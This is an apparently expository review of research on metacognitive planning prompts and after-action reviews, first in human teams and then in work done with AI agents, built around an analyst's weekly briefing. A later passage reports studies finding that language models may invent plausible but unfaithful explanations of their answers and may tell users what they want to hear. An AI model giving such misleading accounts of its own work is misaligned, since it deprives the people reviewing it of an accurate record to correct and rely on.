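On the first brief, the panel group worked 11 minutes longer, which might explain why their briefs were better. Kewenig and colleagues adjusted for time and found the same advantage, but giving the other group 11 more minutes to plan would have been more convincing. On the second brief, both groups took almost exactly the same time, and those who had used the panels still did slightly better. They also wrote clearer instructions, so they seem to have learned something about directing the AI.

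People in the panel group may not have realized that their goals had become clearer. After the first brief, they were more likely to report breaking the task into steps, but not setting clearer goals, even though their later instructions had improved in both respects. The researchers suggest that a list of steps is easy to notice, while having a clearer goal just feels like knowing what one wants.

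### How far to trust the result

Kewenig and colleagues didn't preregister the study, which would have meant publishing their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. That leaves more room for choices that happen to favour a positive result. By chance, more people used AI every day in the group without panels (53%) than in the panel group (39%), although the analysis adjusted for this.

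An AI judge, GPT-5.4, scored the briefs on seven criteria, including argument, evidence and feasibility. To check its scores, the researchers had pairs of people rate 117 of the briefs. They gave the judge ten of these briefs as examples and compared its scores with the human scores on the other 107. The correlation was 0.66, so the judge and the human raters broadly agreed on which briefs were better but often gave different scores.

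The human raters saw a much larger benefit, of about 0.44 points on the first brief and 0.43 on the second, while the AI judge's gaps on the same briefs were around 0.07, small enough to be chance. Headings may explain part of the difference. The panel group's first briefs had more of them, and the human raters saw them, but the researchers had removed the formatting from the judge's copies. But the human raters found the largest difference in feasibility, more than a full point on the first brief, and headings alone are unlikely to make a plan look that much more workable. The true benefit may well be larger than the judge's scores suggest, though it's hard to say by how much.

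The recall result is less reliable. Only 159 people answered the follow-up survey, about half of each group, and people who had written better first briefs were somewhat more likely to answer. The marking was also lenient, since naming the topic of either brief counted as correct for both. When the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, the odds ratio for the first brief fell from 5.07 to 3.24, with an interval from 1.11 to 9.49. Remembering that one wrote about a four-day week is also weak evidence of understanding the work.

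The main limitation for the analyst is that the panels only helped people state a goal and divide a task, which corresponds to the first CSIRO planning question and part of the division of labour. They did not ask people to check a draft as it came in or to review it afterwards, so the experiment supports planning prompts but provides little evidence about monitoring or evaluation prompts. The follow-on brief also came minutes later in the same session, so the experiment did not test whether the better instructions would have lasted until the next week's briefing.

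### Time, rote answers and dislike

Prompts take time to answer. The panels made the first brief take 70% longer, and the extra time matters much more in a 16-minute job than in a three-hour one. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much time a bad plan would waste. If a vague instruction ruins a two-hour run and the analyst notices only at the end, 12 minutes of planning must cut the chance of that by 10 percentage points to save as much time as it takes. If the analyst checks the table of figures before drafting starts, a bad run wastes only about 30 minutes, so the same planning must cut the chance by 40 points. A single two-minute question would need to cut it by only seven.

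This favours a few short questions and an early checkpoint over a long planning session. For a weekly briefing, the analyst can also reuse most of last week's answers. When only an hour is left, it makes sense to drop everything except the count of untraced figures. Some people who used the panels complained about having to specify everything in a short time, and Kewenig and colleagues cite research in which starting work without an AI helped people think critically only when they had enough time.

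A harder problem is that people may answer prompts by rote. The testers who approved dangerous commands more readily as a session went on had also seen the same request many times. Forshaw warns that once friction becomes predictable, people may respond without thinking. In the search tool, users acknowledged a prompt by clicking a thumbs-up button, which shows only that they saw the question.

Letting people write their own questions doesn't seem to solve this. *Do self-created metacognitive prompts promote short- and long-term effects* compared 28 students who learned with prompts they had written themselves with 29 who had no prompts. The prompts had no clear overall effect on how students learned or how well they did, though how students used their prompts was related to their later performance. The groups were small, and students who used their prompts well may have been better students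 to begin with. Still, the results fit the suspicion that people can have a prompt without thinking about it.

The best defence against rote answers is probably to ask questions that the analyst can't answer without looking. An analyst can falsely answer "Have I checked enough?" in a second, but must have traced a figure to answer "Which figure did I trace last, and on which page was it?" Tying questions to events also helps, because the reason for a question is obvious when it follows a failed trace. If a question has had the same answer for two months, the analyst can turn it into a checklist item or drop it.

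People also dislike being prompted. Those who used the panels wrote better briefs, but they rated the AI as less helpful, felt slightly less in control and reported more mental load. Similarly, the people who decided on ingredient swaps before seeing an AI's suggestion gave low ratings to the designs that helped them most. These results fit the common argument that useful effort often feels unpleasant. However, workers can usually switch off an optional tool, so prompts they resent may help nobody after the first week.

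The complaints are also useful for improving the design. The largest increases in load were in keeping track of ideas, writing to the AI, managing the tool, stress and feeling rushed. People reported no reliable increase in the effort of understanding the topic or building an argument. Most of the extra burden therefore seems to have come from operating the panels, and a simpler version might keep the benefit with less effort. Participants asked to be able to revise their earlier choices and lock sentences they were happy with. Kewenig and colleagues suggest spreading the questions across the drafting instead of asking them all at the start. A plain list of six questions on paper avoids most of these problems, although nobody has tested it against the panels.

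### When the AI proposes the answer

The panels prompted people to think about their goal and plan, but an AI also filled in options that they could accept with a click. It's therefore unclear whether the panels count as guiding prompts, since someone who is asked "How will you structure this?" and then given a structure may not do any metacognition.

Suppose a panel asks three analysts who will read their briefing and suggests "senior officials in the energy ministry". The first knows that regional managers read it and corrects the suggestion. The second had never thought about the reader, but considers the suggestion and decides that it's right. The third clicks "accept" to get to the draft. The first two have compared the suggestion with their own idea of the task, though the second had to form that idea on the spot. The third has only sent the AI a longer instruction, most of which the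 AI wrote.

All three might get a better draft, because even a guess about the reader gives the AI more to work with than nothing. So the quality of the first brief in the Microsoft experiment can't show whether people were thinking about their goals. The second brief is better evidence. No AI was suggesting goals or steps by then, yet the people who had used the panels still wrote clearer instructions, so at least some of them must have learned something from the panels.

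People who used the panels may have learned only that a good instruction names a reader, a purpose and a length, and not how to notice when their own goal is vague. That would still be a gain in collaboration skill. On the second brief, 37% of them pasted in large parts of the task wording, not far below the 44% in the other group, so the habit of thinking about the goal didn't reach everyone. The experiment also had no version with empty fields, which would have shown whether the AI's suggestions helped people think or replaced their thinking.

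A prompt counts as metacognitive support only if the worker judges the AI's proposal against something of their own. Forshaw argues that an AI should ask for the user's view before offering its own, because otherwise the user has nothing independent to compare it with and ends up justifying whatever the AI produced. An experiment that Kewenig and colleagues cite offers some support for this order. Students who had to come up with ideas before consulting an AI did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without it.

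Banning suggestions altogether would be excessive. The analyst knows the briefing's readers and their needs better than the agent does, and should write these down before seeing any proposal. For possible errors, the analyst can make a short list and then ask an AI to add to it, since the AI may include some the analyst would never have thought of. The analyst's own list is still necessary, because an AI that doesn't treat a trade revision as important is unlikely to warn that it might miss one.

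The analyst can find out which kind of user they have become by keeping the AI's proposals and marking the ones they changed. If they accept every proposal for a month, the proposals may have been good, or the analyst may have stopped reading them. To help tell which, the analyst could answer the same questions for one briefing without seeing the AI's proposals.

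## The after-action review and its record in human teams

Few experiments on guiding prompts tested questions that people answer after finishing the work. Researchers have studied the after-action review, or debrief, much more. It is a structured review of one finished task that compares what people intended with what happened. Most of this research is on soldiers, clinicians and students, who usually trained in groups.

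### How the US Army came to review its exercises

Until the 1970s, umpires decided who had won the Army's training battles. They judged an assault by the attackers' numbers, speed and even noise, and afterwards the senior umpire lectured the unit on its mistakes. Morrison and Meliza (1999) write in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* that soldiers resented these critiques and often didn't believe them, because the verdict was mostly one man's opinion.

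Soldiers had something better to discuss after a new kind of exercise, in which they wore numbers on their helmets and had telescopes on their rifles. A soldier who could read an opponent's number fired a blank and reported the number, and a controller declared that opponent a casualty. In early trials, soldiers began meeting on their own initiative to work out what had happened. Army researchers turned these meetings into a procedure in the mid-1970s. They also borrowed from the historian S. L. A. Marshall, who had questioned soldiers as a group after battles in the Second World War.

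According to *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, line officers took about ten years to fully accept the practice, and the turning point was the Gulf War, when small groups of soldiers held reviews in foxholes and around vehicles without waiting for orders.

### The procedure

A review works through four questions in order. Morrison and Meliza give a fictional example in which the enemy destroys a tank platoon crossing open ground.

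1. What did we intend? The plan implied that another platoon would already be in position to watch the enemy and give covering fire.
2. What happened? The second platoon crossed the open ground, and no covering fire came.
3. Why did the two differ? The covering platoon had reached its position late.
4. What should we keep or change? The company chooses a method for coordinating movement with covering fire, and uses it next time.

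The order matters because people who start with the third question tend to argue about causes before they agree on the facts. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) tells leaders to collect as many views of the event as they can, including those of the squad leader, the riflemen and the soldiers who played the enemy. Observers write down what they see, with the time and place, so the group can put events in sequence. A facilitator asks open questions but leaves the conclusions to the participants, who also name the person responsible for each change.

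Leaders plan a formal review six to eight weeks ahead and use maps or models of the terrain to conduct it. The review takes 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon and about two hours for a battalion. An informal review needs almost no planning or equipment. In the guide's example, a squad that has just destroyed an enemy observation post goes over the fight using pine cones to represent its members, then applies what it has learned in the next part of the exercise.

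### What counts as a review

Many conversations about past work resemble a review. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, who pooled the research in 2013, counted only those with four elements:

- Active learning: participants work out for themselves what happened and why. Listening to a coach's feedback doesn't qualify.
- A developmental purpose: the aim is to improve, with no punishment or reward attached. This excludes a performance appraisal.
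- A specific event: participants discuss one task or episode, such as Tuesday's sales call, and not their strengths and weaknesses in general.
- More than one source of information: a team compares its members' accounts, or one person compares their own with an observer's notes, a video or other data. This excludes a private diary.

The second element protects the other three, because people who expect a review to affect their pay or promotion have a good reason to hide mistakes. Research on appraisals has found that raters also become less accurate when pay or promotion depends on their ratings.

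The fourth does not require a second person. An analyst who remembers that a briefing went smoothly and writes that down has only made a diary entry. It becomes a review when the analyst compares that memory with the activity log and the results of tracing the figures, because the log may show that the memory is wrong.

### Two estimates of the effect

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis covered 46 samples, with 2,136 individuals and teams. Reviews improved performance by an average of *d* = 0.67, which means a randomly chosen participant who had reviews would outperform one who didn't about 68% of the time. The average review lasted 18 minutes, and longer reviews were not reliably more effective.

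They also described the effect as a 25% improvement, a figure that other researchers, including Muñoz and colleagues (2022), have repeated. With *d* = 0.67, the average participant with reviews would do better than about 75% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if reviews had no effect. The 25% is evidently the difference between those two numbers, since the other percentages in the meta-analysis fit the same conversion. It doesn't mean that scores rose by a quarter.

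Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger effect (0.79). The two results are not directly comparable, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance, while Keiser and Arthur combined several ways of evaluating training. An appraisal by the Australian Catholic University rated Keiser and Arthur's meta-analysis as fairly low in quality, because it did not analyse how much results varied between studies and its checks for missing studies gave mixed results.

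Both averages are probably too high for ordinary work. Three of the 46 samples in the earlier meta-analysis had effects between 2.8 and 4.7, which are implausibly large for a short conversation. Without them the average falls to 0.54. In 29 of the samples, researchers compared the same people before and after reviews, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The 15 remaining samples with a separate comparison group, again without the extreme results, averaged 0.52. Studies with objective measures of performance averaged 0.58, and the six samples from real work rather than simulations averaged 0.56. These figures overlap heavily, but they all suggest an effect of a little over half a standard deviation, which is still larger than the average effect of on-screen prompts on learning.

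The Army replaced the critique on the grounds that people learn more by finding their own mistakes than by hearing about them from an expert, but neither average shows this. The comparison groups in the earlier meta-analysis had no review, so some of the benefit may come from spending 18 minutes on what went wrong, regardless of who identifies the mistakes.

### What makes a review work better

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli compared different kinds of reviews, but some of the groups were tiny.

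| Feature | Average effect (*d*) and number of samples |
|---|---|
| Facilitator | With: 0.75 (34). Without: 0.25 (2) |
| Structure | Exact questions and procedures: 0.69 (13). Specific goals, with freedom in how to reach them: 0.54 (18). None: 0.32 (1) |
| Video or other electronic aids | With: 0.66 (33). Without: 0.62 (6) |

The table's evidence for using a facilitator is weaker than it looks, because only two samples lacked one. Keiser and Arthur, who had more studies, found that self-led reviews were among the most effective when a team reviewed its work as a team, or when participants had an objective record to look at. The record may partly replace a facilitator, since a video can also settle what happened and draw attention to an event everyone would prefer to skip.

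Keiser and Arthur also found that objective records helped consistently, whereas the earlier comparison found almost no difference between reviews with and without electronic aids. The earlier comparison had only six samples in the group without aids, so it could easily have missed a benefit. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* covered 113 after-action reviews in 91 studies. Of these, 92% used technology in the task itself, but only 52% used it to give participants feedback on the task.

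Both meta-analyses found that reviews worked better when they focused on the people whose performance was supposed to improve. Teams that reviewed their teamwork improved by 1.20 when researchers measured the team's performance, and by 0.41 when they measured its members'. The first figure includes two of the three extreme results and falls to 0.55 without them. Part of the remaining gap comes from measurement, because better coordination may not show up in individual scores. Still, it makes sense for a team that keeps missing handovers to discuss them together, and for a person working alone to review their own decisions rather than the department's.

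Keiser and Arthur found that highly structured reviews did better than looser ones in the military, but that the two did about equally well in healthcare. Four fixed questions are probably enough structure for most work.

### Reviewing successes as well as failures

People look for explanations mainly when something goes wrong. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested whether people would improve more if they also examined their successes. They studied 98 soldiers from two companies of an elite Israeli unit during a navigation course. In each exercise, a soldier memorised a route, then walked it alone and tried to reach about five points quickly without opening a map. Afterwards, every soldier spent about 15 minutes reviewing the exercise with a commander.

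In the second week of the course, commanders in one company followed the unit's custom and asked only about failures, while commanders in the other also asked about the decisions behind successes. Both companies improved even though the exercises grew harder.

| Company | First exercise | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 54.4 | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| Failures and successes | 46.4 | 63.9 | 76.4 |

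The second company gained 30 points and the first gained 17. The difference in trend only just reached statistical significance. The second company also started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final lead of five points was small compared with the standard deviations within the two companies, which were 19 and 26. Researchers assigned a whole company to each method, so better commanders could have produced the same result. The army refused to leave any soldiers without reviews, so the study can't show how much either kind helped.

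Interviews with ten soldiers from each company show more clearly what changed. Before the experiment, soldiers in the second company named about seven causes for a failed exercise and four for a successful one. After a week of reviewing both failures and successes, they named about seven for a success. Soldiers who had reviewed only failures still named four for a success, but they too named about seven once their commanders also began asking about successes. The soldiers also gave more explanations about planning and preparation and fewer about conditions on the day.

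A longer list of causes isn't necessarily more accurate, and soldiers may have learned what their commanders liked to hear. But asking about successes clearly got people to examine something they had previously ignored. Doing the same in any review takes little extra effort, and Ellis and Davidi's reviews of successes and failures took no longer than reviews of failures alone.

### Reviews without an expert in the room

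Expert facilitators are expensive, and most people finishing an ordinary task don't have one. In *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, Sohlin, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 12 pairs, each a trainee doctor and a nurse, to review their work either with an experienced facilitator or on their own. Each pair treated four virtual children in emergencies such as sepsis and had 20 minutes after each case for the review. Both groups used the same script.

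A month later, the pairs treated a mannequin while researchers filmed them. On a teamwork scale from 0 to 10, pairs with a facilitator had improved by 1.2 points and those without by 1.4. Only ten pairs remained, four of them from the facilitated group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.1 points in favour of the self-guided pairs to 0.7 in favour of the facilitated pairs, so the result does not rule out a meaningful difference from having a facilitator. Both groups had also attended a lecture and a practical workshop, which may explain some of their improvement.

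Participants rated the facilitated reviews 6.3 out of 7 for effectiveness and the self-guided ones 4.9. Sohlin and colleagues suggest that people may have doubted their own ability to run a review, regardless of how much they learned from it. A low rating therefore isn't a good reason to stop reviewing one's own work.

An app can supply the questions for a review. Seelandt, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting*, tested one with 22 anaesthesia staff at a Swiss hospital. Teams of two or three anaesthetised a real patient for complex surgery, reviewed their work with the app for an average of 12.5 minutes, and then anaesthetised another patient. Their average teamwork score rose from 4.27 to 4.66.

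The team goes too far in concluding that the study confirms the app's efficacy. No group repeated the procedure without a review, so the teams may have improved because they had just worked together. Different raters scored the first and second procedures, and almost all the participants already knew debriefing from simulation training. The study does show that busy clinicians can fit a guided review between two real cases, although another team had to take over their patient while they did it.

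### Short exercises and missing failures

Forty of the 46 samples in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis came from simulations. Simulations suit reviews well because a simulated emergency lasts perhaps 15 minutes, ends with a clear result, and is soon followed by another like it. In ordinary work, the next similar task may be a month away, and people may never find out whether the last one succeeded. Ellis and Davidi limit their findings to tasks with definite right and wrong answers, though they expect the findings to extend to matters of judgement if people get clear feedback. Keiser and Arthur (2022), in *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics*, specifically studied the features of the task, since some strengthen a review's effect and others weaken it.

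The studies also measured success in different ways, including simulator scores, hospital records, experts' ratings and participants' ratings of themselves. Subjective measures gave an average effect of 1.07, almost twice the 0.58 from objective ones. Raters who know a team has just had a review may expect to see improvement, and so may the team. An average across such different measures is a poor predictor of the effect on any one of them.

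In *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, Cradick (2014) had groups of psychology students review their discussions over a semester, online and face to face, and found no overall improvement in their performance. Cradick didn't conclude that reviews are useless in colleges, and course grades depend on much besides group discussions. But null results in master's theses like this one may be missing from the averages, since Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found only two unpublished studies to include. Those two had effects at least as large as the published ones, which is reassuring, but two studies are too few to settle whether the averages are too high.

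Companies often identify a lesson but then fail to apply it. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project and realised that the team was "discovering" mistakes from two earlier failures. According to the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), the Army's current manual on reviews has a chapter on what should follow them, including retraining and rewriting standard procedures. For someone working alone, a lesson should at least change a line in the next plan or checklist. Skills can also fade after a successful review, and Muñoz and colleagues advise trainers to add other measures to make the improvement last.

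### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Everyone in a review knows how the task ended, and this knowledge distorts their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the result seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to rate a decision by how it turned out. Ellis and Davidi cite a study by Dan Zakay in which managers judged their own decisions this way, and generally treated the result as the most important sign of a decision's quality.

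Suppose an analyst prepares one briefing a week for two weeks. In the first week, they skip tracing the ten trade figures to save 20 minutes. Judging by past briefings, each figure has a 3% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is about 26%. All ten turn out to be right. In the second week, the analyst traces every figure, but the statistics office corrects its data an hour after the briefing goes out, which happens to about one briefing in 200. A reader complains about the wrong figure.

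| | Careless week | Careful week |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Left ten figures untraced | Traced every figure |
| Risk of a wrong figure, as known at the time | About 26% | About 0.5% |
| Result | No errors | One wrong figure and a complaint |
| Review that follows the result | "Tracing trade figures is unnecessary." | "Our checks failed. Trace everything twice." |
| Sound review | "We were lucky. Trace the trade figures next week." | "The checks were right. Keep them, and send readers the correction." |

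If the analyst goes by the results, they will drop a check that was worth doing and add one that couldn't have helped, since tracing a figure to the same uncorrected source a second time finds nothing new. In a sound review, the reviewer separately records the decision, what the analyst knew when making it, and the result, then judges whether the decision was reasonable given only what the analyst knew at the time.

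Reviewing only failures would make things worse here. Nobody would look at the careless week, because nothing went wrong, and the analyst would probably take the same shortcut again. This is perhaps a better reason to review successes than the navigation scores, which were close to the borderline.

Results still matter, because they are evidence about whether the estimated risk was right. One late correction is compatible with a rate of one in 200. At that rate, three late corrections in a year of weekly briefings would have a chance of about one in 500, so if that happened, the analyst should conclude that the estimate was wrong. Checking for corrections just before sending might then be worth the time, even though skipping that check was reasonable before.

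Adding people to the review helps with disputed facts, but they usually all know the result too. A record made before anyone knew the result is more useful. If the analyst wrote down the plan, the reasons for it and the expected risks at the start, nobody has to reconstruct them from memory afterwards. A colleague can also read that record and judge the decision before learning how it turned out.

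## Reviewing a finished task done with an AI

After a human exercise, the participants can explain what they were trying to do and apply the lessons to the next exercise. When an analyst reviews a briefing made with an AI agent, the agent that did much of the work may give an unreliable account of it, and may start the next week without any record of the conversation. Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the Army's after-action review for reviewing an AI and tested the result in a controlled experiment.

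### The seven steps of AAR/AI

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues first studied how an AI should explain its choices to people who know the subject but not AI. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* describes their study, in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game, with different explanations or none. No explanation was clearly best. The researchers later suspected that people were spending much of their energy working out how to examine an AI at all, so they wrote a procedure for it called After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI).

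| Step | Question | The analyst's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the review work? | Review three figures, using the log and the sources |
| 2. Explain the AI's objective | What should the AI achieve? | Extract the current value of each figure |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | What should the AI do here? | Which column should it use in this table? |
| 4. Identify what happened | What did it do? | Which column did it use? |
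| 5. Examine why | Why did it do that? | Was the heading unclear, or the instruction? |
| 6. Learn from this decision | Would you let the AI decide this for you? What would you change? | Should it read tables like this one? |
| 7. Learn from the whole task | What went well or badly, and what should change? | What will be different next week? |

The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision. Step 3 comes before the reviewer sees what the AI did, because it's easy to find good reasons for a choice after seeing it.

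Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) explain in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that their method helps one person judge when to rely on an AI, whereas the Army's reviews spread knowledge through a team. The sixth step is therefore to ask whether the reviewer would let the AI make the decision. A facilitator still handles the first three of the seven steps, but an analyst working alone has to do them all.

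In *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) first tried the process with 11 students, who thought aloud while assessing a game-playing AI. Participants in these early studies said the process helped them organise their thoughts, but nobody did the same task without it for comparison.

### Ten faults in a game-playing agent

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI. They assigned 33 of them to the process and 32 to a comparison group by coin flip.

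All participants watched a replay in which two AI players built troops and fought along two lanes. The researchers told them that one of the players would lose and asked them to find problems in its actions. The replay paused at two of the AI's decisions. Participants predicted the next move, watched it, and then opened a diagram of the AI's reasoning, which showed the moves it had considered, the situations it predicted would result, and its estimated chance of winning in each.

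The diagrams contained ten faults, five at each pause. In one, the AI predicted two new troops from a building that could produce only one per round. In another, it estimated its chance at more than 99% after buying one soldier but 0.1% after buying two, although the moves were almost the same.

The researchers measured success by recall, the share of the ten faults that a participant found, and precision, the number of faults found divided by the number of problems reported. Precision falls when someone reports things that aren't among the ten.

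| Average per participant | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23% | 8% |
| Precision | 18% | 12% |

A participant using the process therefore found a little over two of the ten faults, and one without it found fewer than one. The difference in recall was large (*d* = 1.12), and a randomly chosen person from the process group would have higher recall than one from the other group about 79% of the time. The difference in precision was smaller (*d* = 0.51) and only just statistically significant.

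Reporting more problems explains about half of the gain in recall. With 13 reports at the comparison group's precision of 12%, people would have found about one and a half faults. The rest of the gain came from a larger share of the reports being correct. Khanna and colleagues also write that people using the process were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their recall was about three times the comparison group's.

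Even with the process, people missed more than three quarters of the faults, and more than four in five of their reports didn't lead to a fault. The precision figures may be slightly too low, because the researchers had told participants "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem", and some reports probably described poor strategy that wasn't on the list of faults. Sessions also lasted only two hours, which the researchers think was too short for the task. Still, an analyst shouldn't assume that a careful review has uncovered every fault.

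### Which parts of the process helped

Both groups had the same tutorial and both predicted the AI's next move, so the experiment didn't really test the first three steps. Afterwards, people using the process had to say why the AI had acted as it did and what they would change, while the others said only what it had done. The people using the process also answered these questions about each problem they found, could label each problem, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. Any of these differences could have produced the benefit.

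The extra time the process group spent at both pauses could also have contributed. The group didn't report a reliably higher workload, although 14 of the 65 participants skipped the workload questionnaire.

People whose labels named a concept, such as "troop_calculation" or "bad prediction", tended to do better, with correlations of about 0.5. Those who used labels such as "problem2" tended to do slightly worse. Naming the kind of error may help people recognise the next one, or people who understood the faults may have written better labels. The analyst's error log already has room for such labels, so adding them takes almost no extra work.

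The experiment was easier than ordinary work. The researchers had exaggerated some of the faults because people in early trials rarely noticed them. They also chose two decisions that contained faults and trimmed the diagrams to include them, whereas an analyst starts with 40 figures and doesn't know where to look. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, in *Why did my AI agent lose?*, suggest reviewing the whole run first, picking the decisions where something changed, and only then examining the AI's reasoning. They illustrate this with an imagined user and don't report an experiment. The analyst could start with the log and pick out the tables where the agent went back and forth or took unusually long.

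The diagram also showed the actual calculation behind each move. An agent that writes briefings has no such diagram, and when a user asks for its reasons, it writes new text instead of showing the calculation behind the briefing. Participants were also judging somebody else's AI, so they never had to ask whether their own instruction had caused the problem.

### Reviews with chatbots and AI teammates

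In *How Far Are We?*, Choudhuri, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a more ordinary use of AI. They reworded its questions for ChatGPT and put them to 11 software engineering students before and after each of three programming tasks. Six of the students expected ChatGPT to give them all the information they needed for the first task, but afterwards all 11 said it had given them only some. Writing down their expectations made that gap visible. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2023.

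Students in the pilot sessions found the questions burdensome and wrote very little, so the researchers replaced some of them with multiple choice. Everyone in the ChatGPT group did the review, so the study can't show whether the review helped. The study suggests that an analyst with 40 decisions should review two or three properly rather than try to cover them all.

*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested reviews of a simulated mission in which one person supervised two self-driving vehicles. The 66 participants reviewed their first mission through a replay marked with the vehicles' status, an ordinary recording, or a spoken description. Average performance rose from 8.7 to 10.4 on the second mission, with no reliable difference between the formats. No group went without a review, so practice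 may explain the whole improvement. The experimenter also told participants what they should have done, so this was closer to coaching than to a review in which people find their own mistakes.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) proposes an "after-action explanation" for people who work alongside an AI. After building a house with an AI in the game Minecraft, a person replays the session from both points of view on one timeline. They can ask a chatbot questions, such as why the AI kept chopping wood when there was already enough. The chatbot answers from a log of events and a description of how the AI makes decisions, so it doesn't depend on the AI's own account.

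Gu and colleagues described the tool before anyone had tested it with users. They planned an experiment in which people would build three houses, with or without the tool between rounds. They also cite two earlier attempts to explain robots' behaviour from logs, in which the explanations were often clear but not always accurate. Explanations given during the work have also had mixed results. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had an AI teammate explain itself in text or speech while people played, and found no significant benefit to performance.

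### Does the evidence from human teams carry over?

Since there is so little direct evidence, the case for reviewing AI-assisted work rests mostly on research with soldiers, clinicians and students. The argument for applying it to one person and an AI has three premises:

1. Reviews improve the later performance of people who work in teams or train alone.
2. They work because people compare what they intended with a record of what happened, find the cause of the difference, and change what they do next.
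3. A person who has finished a task with an AI can do all of these things.

If all three are true, reviews should improve a person's later work with an AI.

The first premise has good support, though mostly from simulated exercises. The average effect is a little over half a standard deviation. The second is plausible but less certain, because most experiments compared a review with no review and so can't show which part of the review mattered. The third is doubtful, and there are several objections to it.

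After a debrief, every member of a tank platoon can do something differently, but an AI may not remember the lesson, because many AI systems start each session with no record of earlier ones. The analyst does remember, and much of what a review can improve is the analyst's own work, such as choosing tasks, instructing the AI and checking its output. The analyst can also write the lesson into an instruction that the AI receives every week, though this makes up for the missing memory only if the AI follows the instruction.

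A second objection is that the AI may invent its reasons. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a language model produces its explanation in a separate computation after it has produced the answer, and nothing guarantees that the explanation draws on whatever caused the answer. The model may construct a plausible story from the answer alone, and reading more transcripts can't settle whether it did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may tell users what they want to hear, and that asking for an explanation may itself change the answer.

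People do this too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who found that healthy people give plausible but false reasons for their own choices. Reviews of human teams seem to work anyway, perhaps because participants can compare each account with a video or with what others saw.

AI explanations have some value. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had some models predict how another model would answer altered questions. For the best models, seeing the model's explanation of its original answer corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explained themselves more faithfully, although *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear trend among the leading companies' models. Some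 explanations were still badly misleading. One model explained a choice about a car and some pedestrians, but when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it did not choose as its explanation implied it would. The analyst can reasonably treat an agent's explanation as a suggestion about what to test.

A lone reviewer may also have nothing to check their memory against. The agent can give a second account of what happened, but not an independent one. A log, a test result or a colleague can provide an independent check. Objective records helped self-led reviews in human teams, and agents usually leave more detailed records than people do. A colleague can add context missing from the log, such as the fact that the statistics office always revises its September figures. One expert interviewed for *Conceptualising Reflective Use* (2026) likewise stressed being able to "discuss and reflect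 in a team".

People may also review only the AI and not their own part in the task. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of students on an online programming course who could ask an AI for hints. Some had to write a short reflection before each hint, and others after it. Those asked afterwards left more reflections blank, and 11 of the 18 they did write mostly judged the hint, for example "hint was not relevant". Reflections written beforehand said more about the student's own problem. Neither group solved the problems better than students who weren't asked to reflect. The study was small and the students were still in the middle of a task, but an analyst reviewing a finished task could just as easily write only "the agent got it wrong". In a second trial, students wrote more about how to fix an error when the question gave them specific guidance,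 which suggests a partial remedy.

The argument still gives a good reason to review work done with an AI, provided that the analyst has a record and examines their own decisions as well as the agent's. But it doesn't justify expecting an improvement of half a standard deviation, because only the analyst learns in the ordinary way and companies keep replacing the agent.

### Tracing a wrong figure to its cause

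Suppose a reader reports an error in last week's briefing, which put September's machinery exports at $412 million when the statistics office's figure is $438 million. The analyst gathers the written plan, the instruction, the agent's log, the notes from tracing, and the source, then works through the four questions of an ordinary review.

Under the plan, every figure had to match its source in value, unit and period. According to the log, the agent opened the right report. Its table has two columns for September, headed "first estimate" and "revised", and the agent took 412 from the first. The analyst traced the figure, found 412 in the table and ticked it off. The report already contained the revised column when the briefing went out, so the error was avoidable.

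An error that reaches a reader has a cause on each side of the check. Something produced the wrong figure, and something let it through. The tracing notes answer the second question, because the analyst compared the number but not the column heading. There are three likely answers to the first:

- Choice of task: the agent can't reliably read tables like this one, so the analyst should have read it.
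- Instruction: it asked for "the September figure" without saying which of the two.
- AI: the agent can normally handle the table and the instruction, but it slipped this time.

Guessing the cause of a poor answer is risky. In the study by Choudhuri and colleagues, one student got confusing suggestions from ChatGPT and wondered whether the question or the missing error message was to blame. The student could have found out by asking again with the full message. *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026) argues that users have to find the source of a mismatch before deciding what to change in the instruction.

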